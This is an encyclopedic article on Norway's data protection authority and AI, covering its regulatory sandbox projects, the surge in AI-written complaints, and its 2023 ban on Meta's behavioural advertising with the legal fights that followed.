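# Norway's Data Protection Authority and AI: the regulatory sandbox, the Meta case and the complaint over ChatGPT's false murder story

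## Norway's data protection authority and the rules it enforces

Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, enforces privacy law against companies, public agencies and sometimes private individuals, such as people whose cameras film a neighbour's garden. (Denmark's regulator has the same name.) The Norwegian authority has no general mandate over artificial intelligence, but privacy law covers much of the field because developers train AI systems on information about people and their customers use the systems to process more of it. The authority set up a "sandbox" in 2020 to advise AI projects on the law, temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising in 2023, and in 2025 received a complaint that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as the murderer of his children.

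The authority is under the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, which handles its budget and administration. According to the annual white paper to Parliament, *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026), the ministry may not instruct the authority in individual cases or in its professional work as a whole. The authority gives advice, comments on bills and runs a helpline. It can also demand documents, inspect premises, issue reprimands, order changes, ban a use of data, and impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Norwegian law adds a coercive fine, which keeps running until the recipient complies with an order.

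Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the Privacy Appeals Board (Personvernnemnda), a seven-member body that the ministry cannot instruct either, and then go to court. Grindr, the American company behind the dating app, did both. According to Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2025*, the authority fined Grindr NOK 65 million in December 2021, and the fine was upheld by the board in September 2023, Oslo District Court in 2024 and the Borgarting Court of Appeal in 2025. Grindr did not appeal further, so the fine stands, almost four years after the authority imposed it. Newer cases may not move faster. The board received 91 cases in 2025, finished 23 and carried 105 over into 2026, and the ministry put the real waiting time at the end of the year at about 16 months.

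### What the GDPR asks of a company

Most of the law the authority applies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law. Norway is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) with the EU states, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The EEA countries added the GDPR to the EEA Agreement in July 2018, and Norway's Personal Data Act of the same year makes the regulation Norwegian law.

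Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is responsible for what happens to them. It needs a legal basis, which is one of six grounds in Article 6. Processing without one is unlawful, however carefully it is done. The first ground is the person's consent. The other five apply when the processing is necessary for a contract with the person, for a legal obligation, to protect someone's life, for a public task, or for a "legitimate interest" of the controller or someone else that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh.

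Arguments about legal basis often depend on what counts as "necessary". In 2025, for example, the gym chain SATS began to require a picture of every member to stop people from sharing memberships. Clearly, SATS was the controller and the pictures were personal data. Digi.no's *Datatilsynet irettesetter Sats for bildekrav* (2026) reported that the authority found the picture unnecessary for the membership contract, because members get in by scanning a card and nobody compares the face with the picture at each visit. The authority reprimanded SATS for three breaches but did not ban the pictures altogether. SATS had to inform its members properly, tell them that they could object, and respond to the objections it had left unanswered, either by no longer using the member's picture or by showing compelling grounds to continue.

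### How a cross-border case runs

SATS has members in several countries, and a total of 26 complaints against it came from Norway and Finland. To spare companies a separate ruling in every country, the GDPR makes the regulator where a company has its main EEA establishment the lead authority in such cases. Norway's regulator led the SATS case, while Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta. Regulators in other countries where people are affected take part as "authorities concerned". A Norwegian can still complain in Norway about a company based in Dublin, but the DPC normally investigates.

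The lead authority investigates and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise what the GDPR calls a "relevant and reasoned objection". If nobody objects, the draft binds them all. Otherwise, the lead authority can revise the draft and circulate it for another two weeks, or reject the objection, which sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the EEA's regulators sit. The EDPB has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority, with a possible second month for complex cases. After that, a simple majority is enough. The lead authority must base its final decision on the EDPB's binding decision.

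Norway's authority takes part in the EDPB on the same footing as the EU regulators but without a vote, as Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet notes. It can object to an Irish draft, and so help to force a dispute, and it can argue the case in meetings, but the others then vote and the result binds Norway too. The authority took part in about 150 meetings of the EDPB and its expert groups in 2025. The ministry thinks this work has earned it a solid position and good chances to influence European policy, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

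Under this arrangement, Norway participates in far more cases than it leads. In 2025 the authority was concerned in 381 new cross-border cases and led 50, up from 17 in 2024, largely because of the SATS complaints. It nearly always has to work through another country's regulator when dealing with the big technology companies. In exceptional circumstances, however, a concerned authority can order measures on its own territory for up to three months, and the Norwegian authority used this power against Meta in 2023. The EU has also adopted a regulation to speed up and harmonise the ordinary procedure. It applies in the EU from 2 April 2027, and in summer 2026 the Norwegian government opened a consultation on a proposal to adopt it.

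### From a report on AI to a banned app

The authority took up AI early, publishing *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* in January 2018, some months before the GDPR took effect. The report examines how machine learning fits with the new rules and identifies four points of friction: fairness, the rule against reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, the rule against collecting more data than needed, and the duty to explain to people what happens to their data. The second and third are almost inherently difficult for machine learning, since developers often find the best use for a dataset after somebody has collected it for something else, and they tend to get better models from more data.

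Bjørn Erik Thon was director then, and still was in 2020, when the authority had its best-known clash with another part of the Norwegian state. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health had launched Smittestopp, an app that tracked the location and contacts of phones to trace coronavirus infections, and stored the data centrally. At the beginning of that summer, the authority banned the app for breaking data protection law. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, give the ban as an example of the authority's reputation as a powerful regulator. Drawing on an earlier analysis by the researcher Lund-Tønnesen, they also describe how the authority started with dialogue and only later turned to inspection, the ban and criticism through the media. Because it had tried dialogue first, the sandbox it set up the same year was somewhat less of a change of approach than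 it may look.

Thon left in 2022 to become Norway's equality and anti-discrimination ombud. In April, the government appointed Line Coll, then a lawyer specialising in technology and digitalisation, as the new director, and she took over on 1 August (MLex, *Line Coll named new director of Norwegian data protection authority*, 2022). The term is six years and can be renewed once. Coll was still in office in autumn 2026, when Digi.no's *Personopplysninger på avveie* quoted her as director on a new inspection of three hotel chains, prompted by fraud attempts against people who had booked rooms.

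In a talk in December 2022, well before the Meta case, Coll supported a ban on behavioural advertising that targets minors or uses sensitive data, and agreed that the state should look into banning it altogether (*Synspunkter på forslagene fra Personvernkommisjonen*, Coll, 2022). In her foreword to the latest annual report, dated 10 March 2026, she writes that nearly every case now touches on technology and AI in some way. She emphasises the sandbox as a place for dialogue, inspections that lead to guidance for others in the same field, and children. An inspection of schools in 50 municipalities had found hundreds of digital tools in use without proper assessment, which she calls alarming. She is also worried about how large international technology companies train AI models, a concern the authority pursues mainly through the EDPB.

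Coll sometimes asks for more than the authority can do by itself. In July 2026, according to the Teknisk Ukeblad news item *Datatilsynet*, she wanted Parliament to consider halting sales of AI-equipped smart glasses until someone had examined whether they need stricter rules. The authority had not determined whether EEA law would allow a ban, and the minister of digitalisation had already ruled out looking into one.

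### A small office with a large inbox

The authority is fairly small. At the end of 2025 it had 65 employees, 12 of them students in quarter-time posts, and its allocation for the year was about NOK 87 million. It registered 5,532 new cases that year, up from 3,118 in 2019, the first full year of the GDPR in Norway. Complaints from individuals grew fastest, rising 105% from 902 in 2024 to 1,848 in 2025.

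| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at year's end | 69 | 65 |
| Allocation (NOK million) | 83.9 | 87.0 |
| New cases | 4,736 | 5,532 |
| Complaints from individuals | 902 | 1,848 |
| Corrective measures and sanctions | 44 | 36 |
| Inspections on its own initiative | 18 | 55 |

Corrective decisions, by contrast, fell. Datatilsynet says it deliberately avoided sanctions where it could because they take more work. In 132 further cases it found a breach but imposed nothing. It also sent 463 letters reminding organisations of their duties, about twice as many as the year before, and reports that many complaints end with such a letter. Only two of the 36 corrective decisions were fines. Datatilsynet fined the telecoms company Telenor NOK 4 million, and Telenor appealed. It fined Kristiansand municipality, which runs a helpline for children, NOK 250,000. The helpline's website promised full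 anonymity while making visitors' data available to Snap and Meta.

Of the 55 inspections, 50 belonged to the school campaign, which was mostly carried out by letter. All but one were in the public sector, and the only private one concerned cameras in treatment rooms. This is a thin year for a regulator whose director worries about the data practices of large companies, and the authority itself writes that it would have liked to inspect more private firms and more organisations that handle large amounts of data. It appears to be changing course in 2026. Besides the hotels, it has opened an inspection of Schibsted, the owner of the newspapers Aftenposten and VG, which had begun to charge readers of its regional papers who refuse tracking. Digi.no's *Datatilsynet åpner tilsyn med Schibsted* (2026) reports that the authority received more than 30 complaints and ordered the company to document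 how the scheme complies with the law, which Schibsted denies breaking.

The authority can take years to resolve a single complaint. In spring 2024, a woman complained about the Catholic diocese of Oslo, which had collected information about her while examining whether her former marriage was valid. She was not a Catholic and had not consented. The authority notified the diocese of its intended decision in May 2026 and issued a reprimand, one of the mildest sanctions available, that November, about two and a half years after the complaint. The diocese had three weeks to appeal (Digi.no, *Datatilsynet*, 2026). The Parliamentary Ombud looked into the authority's handling times and found in September 2025 that there was justified doubt about its treatment of its oldest cases (Sivilombudet, *Eget tiltak*, 2025).

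### Complaints written with AI

Part of the increase in complaints comes from people using AI to write them. The authority received 4 complaints written wholly or partly with AI in May 2024 and 54 in May 2025. By December 2025, such complaints made up nearly half of the total, according to Mehammer (2026) in *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet*.

Both the number of these complaints and the way they are written cause problems. They typically cite many legal provisions, some of which are irrelevant or do not exist. Yet they describe the facts so generally that the caseworker has to find out which use of data the sender objects to, what happened, and whether the sender ever contacted the company. In the foreword, Coll quotes an employee who said it felt like helping a machine and not a human being.

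It is less clear how much of the growth AI has caused. The authority opened an online complaint form in spring 2024, which probably made complaining easier, but the form cannot explain the strong growth in Sweden and Denmark. *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reported that Ireland's DPC had 45% more contacts in 2025 than in 2024, and that an official there attributed the trend across Europe in large part to language models. Still, some of the people who used AI to write a complaint would have complained without it, only more briefly. Some of the others presumably have a real grievance that they could not have put into legal language before, so AI helps them even if it adds to the office's work.

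The authority is more certain about how the complaints affect its other work. It must handle them, so it postpones inspections and guidance to companies and public bodies. If the trend continues, it sees a considerable risk that complaints will take up all its lawyers' and technologists' time. At worst, it warns, it could breach the GDPR itself, because the regulation also requires it to do those other tasks. Overall handling time still fell in 2025, even though the number of complaints doubled, because the authority used templates, employed student caseworkers and sorted complaints by difficulty. The larger effect seems to be that it imposed fewer sanctions and visited fewer companies than it otherwise would have.

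The authority has asked for legal changes that would give it more freedom to choose between cases, and maintains that efficiency alone will not be enough. In the August 2026 white paper, the ministry expressed understanding, said it would monitor the authority's resources and asked it to keep improving its efficiency. The ministry did not promise more money, although the authority is also due to take on new supervisory tasks under Norway's coming AI law.

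## The AI sandbox and its exit reports, 2020 to 2026

The authority works most closely with AI developers through its regulatory sandbox, in which its staff spend several months with a selected project and work out how the law applies to it. The sandbox is modelled on a similar scheme run by the UK's data protection regulator. According to Paul and Åm, Norwegian officials visited England and talked to the regulator, then lobbied for a Norwegian version for some years before the government mentioned AI sandboxes in its 2020 national AI strategy. *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (Markussen, 2023), an evaluation that the authority commissioned, dates the launch to that autumn. The first projects started in 2021.

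The state paid NOK 3 million for the sandbox in 2020 and 9.2 million in 2022, about 13% of the authority's total allocation that year. In 2022 the funding became permanent, and the scope grew from AI to digitalisation in general. In the first round, 25 projects applied for four places, and in the second, 21 applied for four.

By the end of 2024 the authority had run 16 projects, 13 of which involved the public sector in some way. Officials told Paul and Åm that they had not intended this. But they prefer mature projects whose owners can set aside staff and time, which large public bodies in Norway can do more easily than start-ups.

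### How a project runs

Applicants must be established in Norway and have a project that aims at privacy-friendly innovation, has public value and would benefit from the guidance. They must also be willing to work openly. Officials look for questions that many others share, an approach one official called "helping many by helping one". A company whose problem is unique to it gets ordinary guidance instead.

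Each project has a manager from the authority, who spends about half of their working time on it, and usually two more people, such as a lawyer and a technologist. Applicants list their legal questions in advance, and the first meeting is mostly about narrowing these to a manageable few. Workshops then normally run for three to six months, followed by a public exit report and often a webinar. Datatilsynet writes in its annual report for 2025 that it now has a method for admitting projects continuously and publishing findings faster.

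Datatilsynet describes the sandbox as free guidance in exchange for full openness about the assessments. Participants get no exemption from the GDPR and no approval they can show to customers. The exit report is non-binding guidance. The authority accepts no responsibility if a participant later breaks the law, and it can still investigate and fine that participant.

Regulators abroad have often asked the Norwegians why any business would agree to this. Officials point to Norwegians' trust in public bodies, and say that nothing "horrific" has come up so far because most projects are at an early stage of research and development. The second reason probably matters more, since a regulator has few grounds to fine a business over a system that exists mainly on paper.

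### A legal basis for training

The hardest question in several exit reports is whether the project has a legal basis for training its model. A public body can seldom rely on consent, because people who depend on it are not really free to refuse. It normally has to rely on a public task or a legal obligation, and the GDPR requires both to have a basis in law. An existing statute may well let a caseworker use a person's file to decide that person's case, but it is much less certain that the statute lets the agency train a model on thousands of other people's files.

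The authority's report on Simplifai, a company whose software sorts and archives emails for public bodies, said that a legal basis for using AI to archive does not necessarily cover continual learning by the algorithm.

The same problem stopped a much larger organisation, NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, which was in the sandbox from spring to autumn 2021. NAV's advisers hold meetings about people on sick leave, which also take up the time of the employee, the employer and the doctor. NAV suspected that too many of these meetings were unnecessary, according to Datatilsynet's project page, *NAV*. It wanted a machine-learning model to predict two months ahead who would need follow-up, so that advisers could better judge whom to call in.

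The exit report, Datatilsynet's *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), also covers fairness and explainability, but the project stalled over its legal basis. According to Paul and Åm, the authority concluded that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing data on the insured population to develop the tool. It recommended a clear legal mandate. An official who worked on the case said that when the team met legal barriers to innovation, it would raise them, for instance by pressing the ministry for a change in the law. Yet about three years after the exit report, nothing seemed to have happened, which somewhat surprised the officials, given NAV's size and political influence.

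The authority gave similar advice to a project on learning analytics in schools, run by the municipalities' association KS, the University of Bergen and Oslo's education agency. The partners wanted to train a model on data about pupils' work and use it to suggest exercises. They discussed whether this could count as a legal obligation, since schools have a duty to help every pupil progress. The authority thought it could not, because it was far from evident that schools need a data-heavy AI system to do that. It pointed to the public-interest ground instead, but found the supporting law too weak for training. It advised the partners to seek a proper provision in the Education Act, which was due for amendment.

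### PrevBOT and the police

The Norwegian Police University College brought a more contentious idea, called PrevBOT. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* describes it as a tool that would automatically patrol the open internet to detect and prevent the sexual exploitation of minors. It would use AI to infer something about writers' traits and states of mind from their text. But such a model needs examples of grooming to learn from, and the obvious ones are live chatroom conversations and the records of old criminal cases.

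The authority saw no legal basis for processing live chats to create the "linguistic fingerprints" that would train the model, and no sufficient basis in the Police Databases Act for using past case records. Officials sounded rather milder when they presented the exit report in March 2024. They said that the question of training on real cases had taken 10 to 12 pages to answer, and that the answer was less a yes or no than a "do it this way".

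One official told Paul and Åm that the tool could prevent crime but also become "a mass surveillance tool". The official valued the project because it allowed both sides to be discussed in public early on. The college is free to ignore the advice, though Paul and Åm expect the police to take it seriously.

### Copilot at a university

The third case involved Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's Office programs and already on sale since November 2023. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) wanted to know what a public body must do to use it lawfully. NTNU mapped 15 typical administrative processes and chose three that other public bodies would recognise: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes and handling cases by email. It then gave 15 employees full access to Copilot.

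With full access, Copilot could read every internal document and email that the employee could. The testers had carefully tidied their files beforehand, but this did not solve the problem, because much of the information came from people who had never agreed to the arrangement. For example, a student might write to ask for special exam conditions for health reasons, and Copilot could then read the health data. Copilot could also produce new sensitive information, such as an assessment of how the participants in a meeting had felt.

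In its exit report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), Datatilsynet recommended that organisations assess the specific consequences for privacy, map what data they hold, and decide clearly which tasks Copilot is for. NTNU decided against full deployment. NTNU (2024) called its findings a snapshot of a tool that keeps changing, based on a limited group of testers.

The tool has kept changing. According to NTNU's *Copilot*, students and staff have access to a chat version, but since 19 March 2026 employees have had to use it through Teams. Microsoft was expanding what the chat could do in Outlook, and NTNU wanted time to reassess privacy and security. An exit report on a product like this will go out of date quickly, although the advice to organize one's own files should last longer.

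This project also offers some evidence that helping one organisation can help others. Vestland fylkeskommune (2025), a county authority that ran its own Copilot pilot, reports close contact with NTNU and thanks it for sharing information. Datatilsynet later referred a government committee to the exit report and suggested that universities and colleges coordinate their privacy assessments of new digital tools. Each institution may now have to repeat much of the same work.

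### Sharing data against financial crime

On 18 February 2026 the authority published four reports from a joint sandbox with the Financial Supervisory Authority. All four deal with how far companies may collect and share information to fight financial crime. The banking alliance Eika Gruppen and the consultancy KPMG looked at data sharing between banks to combat money laundering. They concluded that the current rules allow only limited sharing.

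A second project examined what payment providers may share to prevent, investigate or expose fraud, and whether the rules need to change. Stø, the company behind the electronic identity BankID, assessed a new system for countering identity abuse, and Datatilsynet says it used the lessons in its input to the ministry. Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, from the insurance industry, examined a channel through which the public could report suspected insurance fraud. In her foreword to the annual report, Coll says the four projects produced concrete results for both legislation and the industry's own solutions.

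Who writes the reports has also changed. According to Datatilsynet, Eika and KPMG wrote their own final report based on the two regulators' guidance, as did Stø and Finans Norge. This presumably saves the authority work, but readers get the regulators' views through companies with an interest in the answer, which makes these reports somewhat weaker as guidance for others.

### Partner and watchdog

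Paul and Åm's study is mainly about how this way of working affects a regulator. They read the authority's annual reports, the project plans and the exit reports up to February 2025, as well as seminar transcripts, and interviewed three officials between August and October 2024. They did not interview participants or the people whose data the projects would use, so the study is better evidence of how the authority sees its role than of whether the sandbox improves privacy.

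The officials said that before the sandbox, they kept a certain distance from those who sought advice and tended to answer yes or no. Now they call participants partners and look for solutions with them. Paul and Åm see a conflict in this approach, most clearly where the authority treats data protection law as an obstacle to innovation and works to have it changed, as it did with NAV.

In NAV's case this seems less troubling than it sounds. The authority said that the legal basis was missing and left the choice to the politicians, rather than stretching the existing law to fit the project, as a captured regulator might have done. It also still complains in most of its comments on bills that nobody has examined the consequences for privacy well enough.

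Paul and Åm worry that the authority has a reason to tone down its concerns in public because a sandbox needs trust. They also worry that it may lose some of its critical distance over time. The NAV and PrevBOT reports count against this, since the authority published unwelcome findings in both. But outsiders see only what the authority chose to publish, so they cannot rule out either problem.

It is also hard for outsiders to check how projects are selected. The criteria are public, but an internal committee decides what counts as valuable to society. Officials said that they turn away clearly illegal projects and those with little public value, but gave no details of the ones they had excluded. How the themes are chosen is also a little unclear. When the authority announced its fifth round in December 2023, it said that generative AI had emerged as a common thread without specific planning,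 according to DataGuidance's *Norway*. Paul and Åm report that officials justify the focus on language models as a strategic move to build expertise.

The officials largely agree with the criticism about follow-up. "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project," one said. Another thought the authority was fairly unlikely to return with an enforcement action, given how few inspections it can carry out. So nobody systematically checks whether participants take the advice, which looks like the scheme's most serious weakness. A regulator that puts several people on a project for months could reasonably ask a year later what became of it.

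The officials were just as frank about the sandbox's demands on staff, and one said that the authority sometimes has to forgo enforcement "in order to do the sandbox". Inspections rose from 28 in 2022 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 18 in 2024, with the sandbox running throughout, so its effect is difficult to see in the figures. The officials' main defence is that the sandbox teaches them how AI systems handle data, and therefore what to look for in an inspection. That is plausible, but they gave Paul and Åm no example.

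### The AI Act's sandbox

Norway is now preparing another sandbox, under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for AI systems based on their risk. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline for each member state to have at least one in operation. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for running them only on 10 November, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026).

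The Norwegian sandbox will belong to KI Norge ("AI Norway"), a national centre for guidance and cooperation on AI that the government launched in June 2026. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Norway* explains that the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) set up the centre and that the government has chosen the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom) to supervise the AI Act. The data protection authority is to help build and run the sandbox. By the end of 2025 the three agencies had a joint working group and a plan for organising the sandbox, and had started to settle who gives guidance on what. In *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, the government says it expects start-ups and smaller companies to benefit most.

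Participants in sandboxes under the AI Act will get protection from fines that the authority's own sandbox does not offer. Schultz's presentation for Digdir, *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, lists this as an "exemption", in quotation marks. The law still applies to participants, but regulators may not fine them during the project as long as they follow the agreed plan and act in good faith. Critics whom Paul and Åm cite fear that this could amount to an exemption in practice if companies test risky systems on real people. The officials doubted that regulators would learn as much in a sandbox with exemptions, and they expected the European sandboxes to be more secretive.

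Schultz also lists the use of personal data to develop and test certain systems, including ones that make public services better or more efficient. This could matter a great deal for projects like NAV's, which failed because NAV had no legal basis for training on existing data. Whether a sick-leave model would qualify depends on the final Norwegian rules and how strictly the agencies interpret them.

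Those rules are late. The government sent a draft AI law out for consultation in summer 2025, received just under 150 responses, and planned for the law to take effect from late summer 2026. In August 2026 Karianne Tung, then minister of digitalisation, told the news agency NTB that she aimed to present a bill in spring 2027 (Estep, 2026, *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*). That date depends partly on negotiations with the EU about adding the AI Act to the EEA Agreement. Tung stressed that privacy, criminal and copyright law still apply to AI during the delay.

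Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 give companies more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Norway opened a consultation on these changes on 30 October, under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, as Teige (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*. The government will also rewrite the 2020 strategy that led to the first sandbox, according to Jørgenrud (2026) in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*. For now, the AI Act binds Norwegian companies only when their systems are for use in the EU.

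## The ban on Meta's behavioural advertising and what followed, 2023 to 2026

Companies join the sandbox voluntarily, and the authority only advises them. In 2023 it used its enforcement powers against Meta, even though Ireland's DPC is the company's lead authority. The case was about advertising, not AI, but it depended on whether Meta had a legal basis for using the data, the same question that had stopped NAV's project.

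### Contract, legitimate interest or consent

Behavioural advertising selects ads based on what people do, as well as what they have told the company about themselves. Meta records what people look at, click on and write on Facebook and Instagram, infers their interests and shows them matching ads. According to Spilker and Reppen (2026), in *Clash between law power and code power*, such advertising shifted in the 2010s from relying mainly on details like age and place of residence to responding continuously to people's moods, shopping habits and the time of day.

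When the GDPR took effect in the EU on 25 May 2018, Meta relied on contract as its legal basis, arguing in effect that personalised ads were part of the service users had signed up for. noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator the same day. The case passed to the DPC, which investigated for three years and accepted Meta's position in a 2021 draft decision. Other regulators disagreed, and the EDPB overruled the DPC. On 31 December 2022 the DPC fined Meta €390 million and gave it three months to comply. Meta switched its legal basis to legitimate interest and carried on much as before.

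On 4 July 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on both grounds, leaving consent as the only realistic basis for Meta's personalised ads. The case began when Germany's competition authority prohibited Meta from combining data from different sources without consent. The court held that a use of data is necessary for a contract only if the company cannot deliver the main part of the contract without it, and it doubted that personalisation passes this test. On legitimate interest, it held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised ads without their consent, so their rights outweigh its interest.

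### Three months under Article 66

The DPC did not immediately act on the ruling. On 14 July the Norwegian authority intervened under Article 66 of the GDPR, the urgency procedure. According to the EDPB, a regulator can use this procedure in exceptional circumstances, when it sees an urgent need to protect people in its own territory. The measures last at most three months, and the regulator has to ask the EDPB if it wants permanent ones.

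The ban covered only ads based on people's online behaviour and estimated location, and only for users in Norway. Meta could still use information people had put in their profiles, such as their city, gender, age or interests, according to MediaPost's *Norwegian Court Upholds Order Requiring Meta To Obtain Consent For Behavioral Targeting*. The ban applied only where Meta relied on contract or legitimate interest as its legal basis, so Meta could continue behavioural advertising if it obtained valid consent.

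The authority wrote that Norwegians would be "at acute risk" if Meta could delay any longer. It argued that Meta hid its privacy settings so well that only a motivated minority used them, and that many users were young, elderly or cognitively impaired. It also raised a broader concern about democracy, arguing that when Meta chooses which ads people see, it also determines what they do not see, which may reinforce stereotypes and affect political participation. This concern is reasonable, but the ban did not depend on it, because Meta's lack of a legal basis was sufficient grounds.

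Meta said that personalisation, including of ads, was an essential part of its services. It also said that ads let people use those services for free whatever their income, and helped small businesses find customers. It complained that regulators had disagreed among themselves about the law, which it said made it hard to see how anyone could criticise its approach. That was a fair point about the years before 2023, when the DPC had sided with Meta, but a much weaker one after the July ruling.

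### Meta goes to court

Meta had until 4 August to comply. On 3 August it asked Oslo District Court for a temporary injunction to suspend the ban. The court heard the case on 22 and 23 August and ruled for the authority on 6 September.

JURIST's *Norway court upholds ban on Meta Platforms’ behavioral marketing* (2023) sets out the main arguments. Meta said the authority could not direct the ban at its subsidiary Facebook Norway, which was not the controller. The court held that it could, because the subsidiary was an "establishment" of Meta Ireland in Norway. Meta also said it had received no proper notice and no chance to respond, but the court found that earlier correspondence had given it sufficient warning.

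The argument about urgency was more difficult. Meta argued that nothing had suddenly become urgent, because behavioural advertising was widespread and had existed for years. The court replied that the breaches were serious and involved extensive illegal use of large amounts of data. The authority added that it had to act because the DPC had not. The court's answer seems right, because if a long-running breach could never be urgent, a company would gain by dragging out its case. But it also makes "exceptional circumstances" a fairly loose condition.

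*Norwegian Decision Banning Behavioral Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a commentary for the International Center for Law & Economics, called the ban a misuse of the urgency procedure and said that it misrepresented the EU court's ruling. The second criticism has some merit on contract as a legal basis, since the EU court left part of that assessment to the German court that had referred the case. But the EU court's reasoning on legitimate interest, the basis Meta had moved to, was much clearer.

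Meta also argued that the ban was disproportionate and impossible to comply with. Judge Henning Kristiansen dismissed these objections too and ordered Meta to pay the authority's costs, according to The Business Standard's *Norway court rules against Facebook owner Meta in privacy case*. By then Meta had said it intended to ask European users for consent, which weakened its claim that compliance was impossible.

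Meta also tried to appeal the ban within the Norwegian administration. The authority refused to consider the appeal, and the Privacy Appeals Board upheld the refusal because the board has no power over decisions under Article 66. According to Personvernnemnda's *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), the board declined to say whether Meta could appeal to the ministry instead, but noted that the company could challenge the ban's validity in court.

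### From Norway to the whole EEA

The ban took effect on 4 August and was due to lapse on 3 November. On 28 September the authority asked the EDPB to make it permanent and extend it to the whole EEA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Requested binding decision from the European Data Protection Board regarding Meta platforms*.

The EDPB agreed on 27 October and, in its *Urgent Binding Decision 01/2023* (2023), instructed the DPC to impose the ban within two weeks. The DPC adopted its decision on 10 November, and the ban was to take effect a week after the DPC notified Meta, according to EFDPO's *EDPB Urgent Binding Decision on processing of personal data for behavioural advertising* (2023). Norway had therefore secured an EEA-wide ban, although its vote does not count in the EDPB.

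The EDPB also examined whether the law allowed it to presume urgency. Under the GDPR, urgency is presumed when one regulator leaves another's request for assistance unanswered for a month. The regulator that made the request can then take temporary measures in its own country, and the case goes to the EDPB.

An EU regulation on cross-border cases that applies from April 2027 will give national regulators another route to urgent action, according to the justice ministry's consultation paper, *Forslag til endringer i personopplysningsloven* (2026). A lead authority will normally have 15 months to present a draft decision and can extend this by 12 months. If it misses the extended deadline, a regulator that has warned of the need to act can take temporary measures in its own country, and the conditions for an urgent EDPB decision count as met. The DPC's three-year investigation of Meta would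 have overrun the extended 27-month deadline by about nine months. Under the new rules, the Norwegian authority could probably have acted sooner and would have had less need to argue that the case was urgent.

### The daily fine

When Meta did not comply by 4 August, the authority decided on 7 August to impose a coercive fine of NOK 1 million (about €90,000) a day, starting on 14 August. The Norwegian ban ended on 3 November, so the fine could have run for 82 days and reached NOK 82 million, or a little over €7 million. Meta had revenue of about $135 billion in 2023, enough to earn a day's fine in less than half a minute. The publicity probably put more pressure on Meta than the cost did.

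After Meta appealed, the appeals board annulled the fine on 20 June 2024 for lack of a legal basis, so Meta owed nothing. The board had no power over the advertising ban, and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Privacy Board ruling stating that DPA cannot impose daily fines* notes that the ban remained in force.

The case depended on section 29 of the Personal Data Act, which lets the authority impose coercive fines. The section does not exclude cross-border cases, but the board, Personvernnemnda, read it as covering only domestic ones. The board found no sign in the preparatory works that the ministry had meant to allow such fines for urgent decisions under the GDPR's cooperation rules. It would have expected the ministry to settle who hears appeals if that had been the intention. The board also relied on the principle that the state needs clear legal authority to impose burdens on anyone. It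 later awarded Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway NOK 1,911,936 each for their legal costs, about NOK 3.8 million in total.

In a submission to the justice ministry that November, Datatilsynet (2024) wrote that it now had no means of coercion in cross-border cases and that experience showed it needed them. It could put more pressure on a business that operates only in Norway than on an international one, which it called problematic in principle. It argued that an ordinary fine is not a good substitute for a daily fine, because an ordinary fine punishes a past breach, whereas a daily fine gives the company a financial reason to stop.

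The authority asked for a law that allows coercive fines in all types of case. It also wanted to bar the board from hearing appeals against such fines in cross-border cases, because the board had said that it could also review the underlying order when it heard such an appeal. A Norwegian board could then overrule a decision that regulators across the EEA had made together. This is a real difficulty, but the authority's solution would also remove the kind of appeal it had just lost. Companies could still go to court.

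The justice ministry's consultation paper of June 2026 does not take up the request. It proposes to incorporate the new EU regulation into Norwegian law and finds that this requires no other amendments.

### Consent or pay

Meta responded to the EEA-wide ban by asking European users, from 30 October 2023, to choose between accepting personalised ads and paying €12.99 a month for a version without ads. It later added a charge of €8 for each additional profile. Meta considered that users who accepted the ads had given their consent, which was the only legal basis the ban had left open.

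Spilker and Reppen think the Norwegian authority had not expected this answer. They describe it as Meta using its control over the platform's code to get around the law. That is partly true, but the regulators had left room for it. They had banned behavioural advertising only where Meta relied on either of two legal grounds, and the DPC had already ordered Meta to find another. The EU court had also written that users who refuse should get an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta could therefore present the subscription as something the court had suggested.

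The dispute moved on to whether this kind of consent is freely given, as the GDPR requires. On 30 November 2023, the Norwegian Consumer Council and 18 other consumer groups complained to Europe's consumer authorities. They said that Meta was treating privacy as something people must pay for and that its pop-up pushed them to decide before they could get back into their accounts. In February 2024, the council and seven other groups also complained to the data protection authorities. They said that subscribers avoided the ads, but Meta still collected their data and could use it, for example, to target their contacts.

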